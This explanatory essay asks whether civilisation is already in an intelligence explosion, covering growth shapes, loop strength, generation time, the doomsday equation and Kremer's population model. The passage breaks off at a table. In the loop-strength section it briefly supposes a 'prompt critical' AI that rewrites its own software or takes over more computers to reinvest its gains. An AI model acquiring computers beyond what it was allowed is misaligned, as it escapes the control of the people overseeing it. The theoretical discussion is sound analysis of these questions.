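# Is civilisation already improving itself at an explosive rate, and how could one tell?

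## What would it mean for a whole civilisation to be in an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a run of ever greater improvement that starts, in theory, once a machine can design machines better than itself. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, and most people who use the term today mean something that has not happened yet and may never do so. But some writers say that human society has been in one for centuries, or for much longer, because people use each generation of tools and knowledge to make the next. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "intelligence" and "explosion" mean when applied to a civilisation.

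In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design an even better one, and human intelligence would end up far behind.

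Writers on AI still mostly describe an intelligence explosion as a future event. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports on a white paper whose authors include Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist. They warn that AI systems able to automate their own development could make a year's worth of advances in weeks. They also say such an explosion is far from certain, since limits on computing power or diminishing returns could prevent it.

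Tim Tyler argues in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that Good set the wrong condition. Tyler holds that an explosion needs an intelligent system that can modify itself, not a machine that beats every human at everything. In Tyler's view, people and their machines together already form such a system, since nobody could design a modern processor without computers.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that the intelligence explosion is "not the same thesis" as a general economic or technological speedup. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers run copies of human minds as workers, and found that world output would double every few months. Yudkowsky did not count even that as a model of an intelligence explosion, because Hanson's workers are no smarter than existing people and the model leaves out whether anyone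 could invent smarter ones. On this view, intelligence itself must improve, however fast the economy grows. People have gained a lot from agriculture, science and computers, but they could not reinvest those gains in bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could reinvest its gains in its own equivalents of both.

Yudkowsky had made a related distinction in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) between three ideas that people lump together as "the Singularity". Accelerating change is the idea that technology speeds up its own development. The event horizon is the idea that nobody can predict a world run by minds smarter than their own. The intelligence explosion is the idea that minds will improve the way minds are made. In these terms, what Tyler calls the intelligence explosion looks much more like accelerating change.

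That line has become harder to draw. The research organisation Forethought, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, applies the term to three cases: AI improving its own software, AI improving software and chip technology, and a "full-stack" case in which AI also improves the production of chips, which involves building new factories. In the full-stack case, a large part of an industry improves itself. In March 2026, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who hold posts at Google and several universities, revived Tyler's claim in a new form. They wrote in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the explosion is "already here", and that there were earlier ones. They argue that the earlier ones happened through language, which let knowledge build up across generations, and through writing, law and bureaucracy, which let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members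 could, rather than through upgrades to individual brains.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

People use the word "intelligence" in two senses, and much of this disagreement comes from switching between them. In everyday speech it means individual cognitive ability, the sort IQ tests try to measure. In a broader sense, common in writing about AI, it means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Individual cognitive ability contributes to the ability to achieve goals, but the two can differ greatly. For example, no single person, however able, could put a spacecraft on the moon, because that takes thousands of people along with their factories, fuel, records and budgets.

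Only the broad sense of intelligence clearly applies to a civilisation. The individual sense applies only as an average over its members, and that average is a poor guide to what the society can do. People today do not have noticeably larger brains than people had 20,000 years ago, yet together they can do vastly more. Evans and colleagues use the broad sense when they describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the wider economy. They say the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe. This is at least arguable if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, though it would be nonsense as a claim about individual ability, since clay tablets and storehouses cannot take a test.

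A group can become more intelligent even if none of its members do. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might pass from general human ability to superintelligence, the intelligence of human organisations seems to depend mainly on parallel work and specialisation. People working in parallel can take in and think about more than one person could, and specialists can do together what a group of identical members could not. Parallel work and specialisation can both grow for a long time without any change in the brain, through larger populations, better communication and a finer division of labour.

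On the broad definition, though, it is hard to tell a rise in intelligence from ordinary economic growth, because a country that becomes richer can achieve more of its goals. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the two distinct. Intelligence in this sense is also hard to measure, so researchers use proxies such as population or gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, preferred GWP to population as an indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. That choice is reasonable, but a finding about GWP is a finding about intelligence only if one accepts GWP as a proxy for it.

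### Four shapes of growth

"Explosion" is just as ambiguous. In Tyler's synopsis of *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, it means exponential growth due to a chain reaction. That is a good definition, and it fits a nuclear bomb, but it is easy to meet. A savings account with a fixed interest rate also grows exponentially, because the interest earns interest.

The level of a quantity is how much of it there is at a given time. Its growth rate is the percentage by which the level rises in a year, and its doubling time is how long the level takes to double. Acceleration here means a rise in the growth rate, so an economy that grows by 3% every year is not accelerating, however large it becomes.

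The four quantities in the table all start at 100 and initially grow at 3% a year. They differ only in their later growth rates.

| Shape of growth | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 33 | Growth rate in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 130 | 160 | 190 | 199 | 1.6% |
| Exponential | 135 | 182 | 246 | 269 | 3% |
| Doubly exponential | 143 | 238 | 487 | 637 | 8.5% |
| Hyperbolic | 143 | 250 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 30% |

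Linear growth adds the same amount every year, here 3 units, which is a shrinking percentage of the rising level. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays at about 23 years. In doubly exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, here doubling every 20 years. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to the level. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the next about 8 and the one after that about 4. These times add up to a finite total, so the formula reaches infinity after about 33 years.

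Three of these shapes belong to one family, which a single equation describes:

growth rate = s × level^B

Here s is a constant that sets the overall speed, and B, the scale exponent, determines how the growth rate changes as the quantity grows. When B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on the level, so growth is exponential. When B is below 0, the growth rate falls as the level rises (linear growth is the case where B is −1). When B is above 0, the growth rate rises with the level. The hyperbolic row in the table has B equal to 1, but any positive value leads to infinity at a finite date, because each doubling of the level multiplies the growth rate by 2^B and shortens the next doubling by the same factor. With B at 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and a quantity that starts at 3% growth would reach infinity after 67 years instead of 33. The exact value of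 B therefore affects the date, but whether B is above 0 matters most.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) writes the same family as dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the level and r is B + 1. He points out that it leaves out doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level. Such growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. A forecaster who assumes the equation will therefore treat every acceleration as the start of a hyperbola. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continues, the quantity will stay finite for ever. The doubly exponential and hyperbolic quantities in the table both stand at 143 after ten years, so it may be very hard to tell the two kinds of growth apart early.

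Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and treats the hyperbola as a description that may hold for a while, before some limit stops the process. One such limit is generation time, the time between an improvement and the next improvement it makes possible. Ord shows that when improvements come in separate steps, growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Some steps, such as developing a new way to make chips, take years or decades, so Ord thinks it more likely that growth will accelerate but stay finite.

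Exponential growth is the pattern that people most often mistake for acceleration. On an ordinary chart it looks almost flat for most of its length and then shoots upwards, and where it seems to take off depends on where the chart stops. At 3% a year, half of the final height always comes in the last 23 years, so charts drawn in 1800 and 2026 would each seem to show an explosion that had only just begun. Roodman uses the standard remedy, a vertical axis on which every tenfold increase takes up the same space. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and acceleration as a line that bends upwards.

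### Three readings of the claim

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast in July 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). People still chose the research goals and checked the results at the time, so Altman presumably did not mean that AI was running the whole research loop by itself. It is often unclear what people mean by such remarks, or by the larger claim about civilisation. They could mean at least three things, which call for different evidence.

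On the feedback reading, the claim is that society's improvements help to bring about further improvements. The evidence for this is cases where someone can trace how one advance sped up the next, along with estimates of how large the effect was. People can agree on the cases and still describe them differently. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that some observers see researchers' use of AI as an early stage of Good's loop, while others compare it to the switch from paper to spreadsheets. Feedback alone also doesn't determine the pace of progress. If each new tool makes researchers 10% more productive while the remaining discoveries become 10% harder to make, the feedback is real but the pace of discovery doesn't change. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) likewise accepts that AI already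 helps to improve itself but judges the loop too weak to sustain itself, let alone run away.

The acceleration reading is more demanding. It holds that the growth rate has risen and that feedback raised it. Long records of population or GWP help test the first claim, since B can be estimated from them. The choice of period matters, because records of the last ten thousand years and the last sixty may support opposite conclusions. The second claim needs evidence about causes, since the growth rate can also rise when poor countries adopt techniques that rich ones already have, or after a single change that never repeats.

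Whether progress is accelerating also depends on how it is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen by roughly the same amount each year. An Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is wrong, so anyone who claims that progress is accelerating has to specify what is progressing and on which scale before the claim can be true or false.

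On the outpacing reading, the claim is that change now comes faster than institutions can respond to it. Axios quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the claim that the explosion is already here, as warning that AI is advancing faster than the law, the economy and democratic government were designed to cope with. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that developments will force consequential decisions in rapid succession, many of them hard to reverse. Change can outpace institutions without accelerating. If a technology doubles in power every year, its growth rate is constant, but a legislature that needs five years to pass a law will be regulating something 32 times as powerful as what it first discussed. Growth could also, at least in principle, accelerate without outpacing institutions, if they used the same new tools to speed up their own work.

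World output figures are therefore a poor measure of whether technology is outpacing society's ability to respond. A more useful measure is response time, the years between the first credible warning about a technology and a binding rule or working safeguard, compared with how far the technology advanced in those years.

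## Does using tools to make better tools already count as recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. People mostly use the term for AI, but the system doesn't have to be a machine or work alone. Ord applies the term to cases where humans still do almost all the work of building the next AI. If the system can include people, then a blacksmith who forges a better hammer and uses it to make a better anvil may already be taking part in recursive self-improvement.

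### The case that it does

In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler argues that networks of people and machines design today's machines, and that both the machines and the links between people keep improving. He calls it a fallacy to claim, as a common objection does, that no explosion can have begun because humans design the machines and individual humans aren't getting smarter. His main example is programming. When he started, programmers wrote in machine code and spent much of their time squeezing programs into 32 kilobytes of memory. Programming languages have since removed most of that drudgery, and other software tests code, rearranges it and finds errors.

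Tyler expects machines to take over the rest of the work just as gradually, so he doubts that progress will suddenly speed up when humans are no longer involved. By then, he thinks, machines will already be writing most of the code, and people will review it less and less often as they come to trust it.

Ramez Naam made a similar argument about companies in 2010, which Vinding quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. His example is the chip maker Intel, which designs its next chips on computers that run on its current ones. Faster chips let those computers run more sophisticated simulations and let the design software take over more work from the hundreds of people on each project. Naam considers such a company a superhuman intelligence, because no individual could do what it does. But he noted that growth at Intel and Google was slowing as they got larger. He concluded that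 neither superhuman ability nor the ability to self-improve always leads to runaway growth, because other forces slow growth down.

Vinding argues that only the world economy as a whole, with its full set of tools, can improve itself, since even the largest technology company contributes only modestly to that economy and depends on it entirely. If a million times as many agents suddenly started writing better software, Vinding thinks hardware production and energy would soon hold them back, and further progress would again require advancing the entire economy. On this view, asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can, and Vinding is sceptical, partly because of recent growth trends.

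Tyler, Naam and Vinding all accept that tools already help to make better tools. Tyler infers that the explosion is under way, while Naam and Vinding infer that such loops are too ordinary to be a sign of one. Showing that a loop exists therefore gives either side little support unless they also know how strong it is.

### The push test

Yudkowsky proposed a test for this in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), which argues against Tyler by name. It begins with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. After hearing about compound interest, the friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. The friend calls this recursion, since past earnings have raised future earnings. Yudkowsky answers that it happened only once. The friend's cumulative earnings now rise by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000, which is still linear growth.

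To get exponential growth, the friend would have to reinvest the interest, then the interest on that interest, and so on. If the friend held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, the holding would grow by 4% a year and double in about 18 years.

The friend then offers to buy a $100 bond every year. This repeats, but it still isn't a strong loop. To show why, Yudkowsky imagines that the friend unexpectedly receives $10,000. If the friend buys $100 of bonds each year regardless, the windfall makes no lasting difference to what the friend earns. If the friend always invests half of any money received, the windfall adds $5,000 of bonds, and the interest on those bonds buys more. A friend who invests 0.1% of all earnings has a true loop, but a very weak one.

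The push test is to raise the level from outside and see whether the rate of progress changes. Yudkowsky applied it to Intel, using "Moore's law" loosely for a doubling of computing power every 18 months. He imagined Intel's engineers working first with computers from 1998, ten years out of date, and then with computers from 2018, sealed so that the engineers could use them but not learn from their design. He guessed that neither change would matter much, and that the next doubling would take perhaps 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones. He reasoned that Intel probably spent far more on salaries and factories than on computing, so computing power was unlikely to be limiting its research.

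Those guesses imply a value for the scale exponent, B. Ten years of doubling every 18 months multiplies computing power by about 100. If that hundredfold increase speeds up progress by only about 6%, B is about 0.01. Because B is above zero, growth would accelerate, but very slowly. Even with no other obstacle, growth under the formula would take about 180 years to reach infinity.

For contrast, Yudkowsky imagined that everyone, including the engineers, was software running on the chips the engineers made. He stressed that this was not remotely realistic. In this world, doubling the speed of the chips doubles the speed at which everyone thinks and works. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into three years. If someone gave these engineers chips from six doublings ahead, they would progress 64 times as fast. Here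 B is 1, which gives hyperbolic growth. Computers help to make better computers in both versions of Intel, but faster chips speed up progress far more in this one.

Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel and invited corrections. One commenter soon objected that engineers must simulate a chip before making it, and that modern chips are too complex for 1998 computers to simulate. On this view, using the old computers would delay Intel by far more than a month. Someone replied that Intel could link many old machines together.

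A former Intel employee, whom other commenters called Jed, also thought Yudkowsky was wrong. Jed had spent two years in the part of the company that develops manufacturing processes, and estimated that progress there rose almost in proportion to computing power. A chip's slowest signal paths limit its speed, and better simulations let designers cut their safety margins on those paths. Linking old machines together was not an easy substitute, because few people could write software that ran well on many processors at once.

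Asked for a rough figure, Jed guessed that computers from ten years ahead would speed up design cycles by hundreds of times. But he also assumed, "very conservatively", that they would not help develop manufacturing processes, where much of the work is physical experiment. Those processes limit how many transistors fit on a chip. So if Jed is right, Yudkowsky greatly underestimated the effect on design but may still have been roughly right about the number of transistors. Better tools can greatly improve one stage of a loop and barely affect the whole loop if another stage doesn't improve too.

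The comments also show how easily people confuse necessity with strength. Tyler is right that nobody could design a modern processor without computers. Electric light is also necessary, but brighter offices wouldn't produce faster chips. The push test measures how much more of something would help, which may be little even if the work would be impossible without it.

Tyler gave a better reply, arguing that Yudkowsky had made the wrong calculation. He agreed that Intel's chips have only minor direct effects inside Intel, but said they also help people around the world write the software and design the components that Intel uses. A fair test would therefore take modern computers away from everyone, and the slowdown would surely be much greater than for Intel alone. Nobody can run that experiment, so we have to estimate the strength of civilisation's loop from less direct evidence.

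### Loops that do not accelerate

Robin Hanson raised a different objection in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He pointed out that recursion can mean either accelerating growth or a loop of factors that each encourage the next. Under the first definition, we can't call a system recursive until we've shown that its growth accelerates. Toolmaking obviously fits the second definition, but we would still have to show that the loop makes growth accelerate, because, as Hanson noted, some loops don't.

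For example, suppose better lenses help people make better microscopes, which help them make better lenses. If each round takes a year and improves both by 10%, quality will rise by 10% a year for as long as the pattern lasts. The loop is real and does not weaken, but growth is exponential and B is 0. If the first round adds 10% and each later round adds only half as much as the one before, quality will level off about 20% above where it started.

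Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither definition. To him, recursion was a difference between two versions of a system, such as Intel with engineers who use its chips and Intel with engineers who run on them. Hanson answered that he couldn't see how to separate a "tremendous" effect from a "fractional" one outside a very simple model. His objection seems fair, because even with the number from the push test, people still have to decide how large it must be to count as an explosion.

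Hanson regards loops in which tools improve one another as a normal source of growth. Sometimes a group of tools enters a "storm" of mutual improvement, but these storms usually run out quickly. He counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to augment human intellect. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a working mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. Hanson thought this was close to an ideal case for a runaway loop, since Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century years before most people did. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools don't seem to have made the team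 radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky's is that the loop was too weak, since a mouse saves its user some effort but doesn't design a better mouse. He suggested, trying to be generous, that a computer gave people like Engelbart a 10% advantage. Hanson asked whether a modern office worker was really only 10% more productive than one from the 1950s. Yudkowsky accepted that the gain was much larger for some tasks, but he was counting only the part that helps make the next generation of tools.

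These explanations fit together. If most of a team's insights come from outside, most of its progress doesn't depend on how good its own tools are. Engelbart's work is therefore a good example of weak recursion in one laboratory, but weaker evidence about civilisation. The mouse and hypertext eventually reached millions of people, including those who make computers. The improvements these people made count towards the wider loop, even though they came too late to help Engelbart's team.

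### Loop strength

Physicists have an exact measure of how strongly a nuclear chain reaction feeds itself. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The loop strength, k, is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. Applied to technology, k is how much further improvement one unit of improvement causes.

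Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept k below 1. On 2 December 1942 the team slowly pulled out the last rod. Each time they moved it, the neutron count rose for a while and then levelled off. A loop behaves this way when k is below 1, because each stray neutron starts a chain of limited length. At a k of 0.9 the average chain contains ten neutrons, and at 0.99 it contains a hundred.

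At 3:25 p.m., Fermi ordered the control rod out by another twelve inches and predicted that this time the neutron count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before the team shut the reactor down. The average number of new fissions caused by each fission, k, was 1.0006. If k had been 0.9994, the count would have levelled off again.

The reaction grew slowly enough to control because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when the fragments of split atoms break down further. The remaining "prompt" neutrons come out at once, but on their own they had a k of only 0.9946, so the chain couldn't continue without the late ones. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

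At a k of 1.0006, neutrons need about 1,155 rounds to double, however long a round takes. With the delayed neutrons, the average round took about a tenth of a second. With prompt neutrons alone it would have taken less than a ten-thousandth of a second. So the speed of a loop depends on its generation time as well as its strength, and for a steady loop the relationship is simple:

growth rate ≈ ln(k) ÷ generation time

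Yudkowsky uses k to sort predictions about self-improving AI into three cases, which he calls fizzle, combustion and explosion. In a fizzle, k is below 1. The easy discoveries run out quickly, and each further gain takes far more effort than the one before. Even millions of copies of a great mathematician like John von Neumann would then achieve only a little more than a single copy would.

Hanson and Yudkowsky discuss a real program that behaves this way, the optimising compiler. It makes other programs run faster, and programmers can run it on itself. Yudkowsky supposed that the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, which gives it time to find a few more improvements on the next pass. The total gain would then rise from 20% to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never pass 25%. Here k is 0.2. The compiler works on itself more directly than any blacksmith does, but it soon stops improving.

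In combustion, k is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky's model for this case is the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as people make discoveries and reinvest what they gain. If AI simply joined that process, growth would gradually speed up, and people would have some chance to react to the unprecedented changes. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.

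In an explosion, k is well above 1 and the rounds are short. Yudkowsky has in mind an AI that rewrites its own software or takes over more computers, so it can reinvest its gains without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He calls such an AI "prompt critical", a term from nuclear physics.

Yudkowsky's scheme is therefore consistent with much of Tyler's position. It describes civilisation as a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the remaining dispute is whether such a slow one should be called an explosion. The scheme also puts Hanson's objection into numbers. If k stays constant above 1 and the rounds stay the same length, growth is exponential. The growth rate rises only if k rises or the rounds get shorter.

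The figure for civilisation is only a metaphor, though, because nobody counted how many discoveries each discovery led to. Yudkowsky remarked in the debate that discoveries differ too much to be measured in a common unit, although Hanson pointed him to a large economic literature on where innovations come from. Nor can k be calculated from a growth rate alone, because it also depends on how long a trip round the loop takes. If the economy grows by 3% a year and a trip takes one year, k is 1.03, barely enough for the loop to sustain itself. If a trip takes 25 years, the same growth requires a k of about 2.1.

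### Generation time

Ord's 2026 paper is about AI, but most of its mathematics applies to any feedback loop. It starts from the case where growth is smooth and its speed depends only on the level. The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by the current speed. Adding up these times, from the starting level to infinity, gives the time that the whole climb would take:

time to infinity = ∫ dA ÷ f(A)

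Here A is the level and f(A) is how much it rises per year at that level. In the formula, A reaches infinity on a definite date if the sum is finite, and never reaches it otherwise.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. In doubly exponential growth, where f(A) is proportional to A × log(A), they shrink more slowly, roughly like 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼, and their total grows without limit. The sum of these fractions passes 4 after 31 terms and 10 after more than 12,000.

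Ord describes one way this could happen in practice. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Total progress is then proportional to A × log(A). In the smooth model this possibility is narrow, because a slightly stronger effect, such as A × log(A)², makes the formula reach infinity in a finite time.

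But real improvements arrive in steps, because someone has to finish one tool before anyone can use it to make the next. If each step takes a fixed time, only a limited number can fit into any finite period. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, however quickly the gains increase. Even f(A) = A², which gives a hyperbola in the smooth model, gives only doubly exponential growth when the steps have a fixed length. The total also stays finite if the steps get shorter but never fall below some minimum, such as a month or even a second.

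Ord compares two loops to show how much depends on how quickly the rounds get shorter. In the first, the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and the level is multiplied by 2^A each round. That growth is extremely fast, but the level never reaches infinity in a finite time because the lengths of the rounds add up to an unlimited total. The second loop does reach infinity in a finite time, even though each round adds less to the level than the one before (1, then ½, then ⅓), because its rounds shorten very slightly faster.

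Generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes, is easily confused with doubling time. Suppose each round takes one year, and the level doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and rises sixteenfold in the third. The generation time is constant and the level will be finite in every future year, even though the doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then three, and a chart would seem to be heading for a vertical line. In Yudkowsky's example of engineers running on chips, by contrast, each new chip shortens their next round of work. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a similar loop in 1985, with a first doubling of two years and infinite computing power after four.

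Ord expects an AI feedback loop to speed up while its rounds are getting shorter, settle into a faster exponential once the rounds reach their minimum length, and eventually level off. He warns that measurements over a limited period can't prove which course a process will take, because the condition for reaching infinity depends on the whole future path. A process can be dangerous without approaching infinity. If AI research ran ten times as fast, society would face a decade of progress every year.

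### Society's slow steps

Ord doesn't apply this to civilisation as a whole, but it extends fairly naturally. Society has many loops of different lengths. A programmer can improve a tool in the morning and use it in the afternoon. A new chip plant takes years to build, and a new way of making chips can take decades to develop. Training a new researcher from birth takes more than twenty years. As long as progress depends on new people and new facilities, these slow steps set a minimum generation time. If so, civilisation can't follow a hyperbola all the way up, however well one fits its past.

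Growth could still accelerate for a long time. If each generation trains more scientists than the last and gives them better instruments, it may add more to knowledge, which would raise k without changing the generation time. A shorter generation time would also speed up growth. In the earlier example of a 25-year loop with a k of 2.1, halving the generation time would raise growth from about 3% a year to about 6%. Growth would accelerate during the change and then hold steady at the new rate. Printing and the internet plausibly shortened part of the loop by getting discoveries sooner to the people who could use them, though they did much less to shorten childhood.

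The Chicago pile suggests that slow steps could limit the rate of improvement even if they account for only a small share of all improvements. More than 99% of the pile's neutrons were released almost instantly at fission, but the reaction could not keep going without the delayed ones, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived. Quick improvements to software and working methods may likewise fade out unless new people and new equipment renew them. If the quick improvements ever became self-sustaining, as some people expect once AI can do AI research, the slow steps would no longer limit growth, which could then speed up very suddenly.

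## Does long-run history show growth that speeds itself up?

If civilisation's feedback loop gets stronger as society grows, growth should have been faster when population or output was higher, and estimates of the scale exponent, B, should be above zero. Researchers have found this pattern in records of population and gross world product (GWP) over most of history, though it is harder to show that feedback caused it.

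### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, but they started from a standard equation in biology, in which a population's growth rate is births minus deaths per member. (They called this rate "productivity", which here doesn't mean output per worker.) With unlimited food and no enemies, the rate stays constant and the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that the rate falls as a population gets denser, because its members compete for food and predators find them more easily. This produces an S-shaped curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

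Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that the opposite might hold for people. Animals that can't communicate well have to compete with one another. People can form coalitions, and if enough of them do, the whole population behaves like a single player whose only opponent is nature. A bigger coalition is more versatile, so it should be better at fending off hazards and improving living conditions. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

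growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

The constants a and k come from the data, and 1/k is the scale exponent, B. Solving the equation gives the population in any year t:

N = K ÷ (t₀ − t)^k

Here K is another constant, and t₀ is the date on which the formula reaches infinity.

Von Foerster and his colleagues found 24 estimates of world population in the literature, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had k at 0.990, which makes B about 1.01, and t₀ at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. The exact day was von Foerster's birthday and was meant as a joke, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in an interview with Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

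With B so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The team calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the figures available to him, and Napoleon to within 30. Running the formula backwards gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which isn't absurd. But it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The team expected this sort of failure, because the assumption that people communicate makes less sense the further back one goes.

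One way to check for this pattern is to plot 1 divided by the population. If B is 1, that number falls by the same amount every year, so the chart shows a straight line heading for zero. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, drew this chart with data up to 2023. The data fit a straight line well only between about 1700 and 2000, and that line would reach zero in 2030. Growth also accelerated between 3000 BCE and 1700, but much more gently. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) also supports the 1960 equation for the industrial era. Better data therefore support the date fairly well, but not the claim that a single curve covers two thousand years.

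Population kept up with the curve for decades. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 note called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population later fell behind, and the world had a little over 8 billion people when the date arrived. Von Foerster and colleagues had joked that people's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They called for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the population steady by keeping families to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that critics who treat the date as a serious forecast have missed both the joke and the proposal.

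The fit shows that growth sped up as population rose, but not that cooperation was the reason, because any other cause with the same effect on growth would have produced the same curve.

### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered an economic explanation and a way to test it. His model describes how people affect technology and how technology affects the number of people.

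The first part relies on a peculiarity of ideas, which is that any number of people can use one without using it up. It costs no more to invent a plough for a million farmers than for ten. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and all of them can benefit from every idea. With A for the level of technology, P for population and g for how inventive each person is:

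growth rate of A = g × P

The second part comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that the food supply limits population. Kremer assumes that output is A × P^α, where α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less than the one before. Dividing by P gives output per person:

output per person = A ÷ P^(1−α)

When people have more than they need to subsist, the population grows until output per person is back where it started. If output per person always returns to the same value, P^(1−α) must rise in proportion to A. For example, suppose α is two-thirds. Then the cube root of the population rises in proportion to technology, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people, and a doubling supports eight times as many. In general:

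growth rate of P = growth rate of A ÷ (1 − α)

Substituting the first equation into this one gives:

growth rate of P = [g ÷ (1 − α)] × P

Everything in the square brackets is constant, so the growth rate is proportional to the population. That makes B equal to 1, almost exactly the value von Foerster's team had found by fitting a curve.

The loop can still accelerate growth even if ideas get harder to find. With α at two-thirds, doubling the level of technology multiplies the number of potential inventors by eight, so growth speeds up unless the next percentage gain in technology becomes at least eight times as hard. Kremer considers the case where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate then rises with the two-thirds power of population, so B falls from 1 to about 0.67, but growth still accelerates.

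However, the loop needs extra output to turn into extra people. Kremer pointed out that technology would eventually improve faster than people could reproduce, raising incomes, and that people with high incomes tend to have fewer children. His model therefore predicts that population growth will accelerate for a very long time and then slow down.

To test the model, Kremer compared population with the population growth that followed it in 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth per year, with a standard error of 0.03. This relationship gives annual growth of 0.09% for the year 1 (the estimated rate was 0.06%), 0.47% for 1800 (estimated 0.58%) and 1.6% for 1960 (estimated 2.0%). Starting the analysis in 200 BCE hardly changed the result. When Kremer estimated the exponent instead of assuming it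 was 1, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he stopped in 1960, but he advised treating these values with skepticism.

Historians' estimates of early populations are rough, which matters more for whether the acceleration was smooth than for whether larger populations grew faster, as Kremer found. Random errors would tend to hide this pattern rather than create it. If the estimate for one century is too low, growth over the next century will look too fast, so a low population will seem to go with high growth.

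### Five regions that lost contact

A rising curve can't rule out that technology sped up by itself and population merely followed. Kremer gave two arguments against this explanation. First, existing technology would have had to speed up further progress so strongly that when technology doubled after the Second World War, it should have started improving about eight times as fast, which clearly didn't happen. Second, the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BCE, created a natural experiment when rising seas covered the land bridges that had connected several parts of the world. If larger populations produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced the most by 1500, when Europeans had just re-established contact with the Americas.

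The table shows Kremer's figures for 1500. The last column gives the density his formula predicts if every region started with 0.031 people per square kilometre and the inventiveness of each person is set so that the prediction for the Old World matches its actual density.

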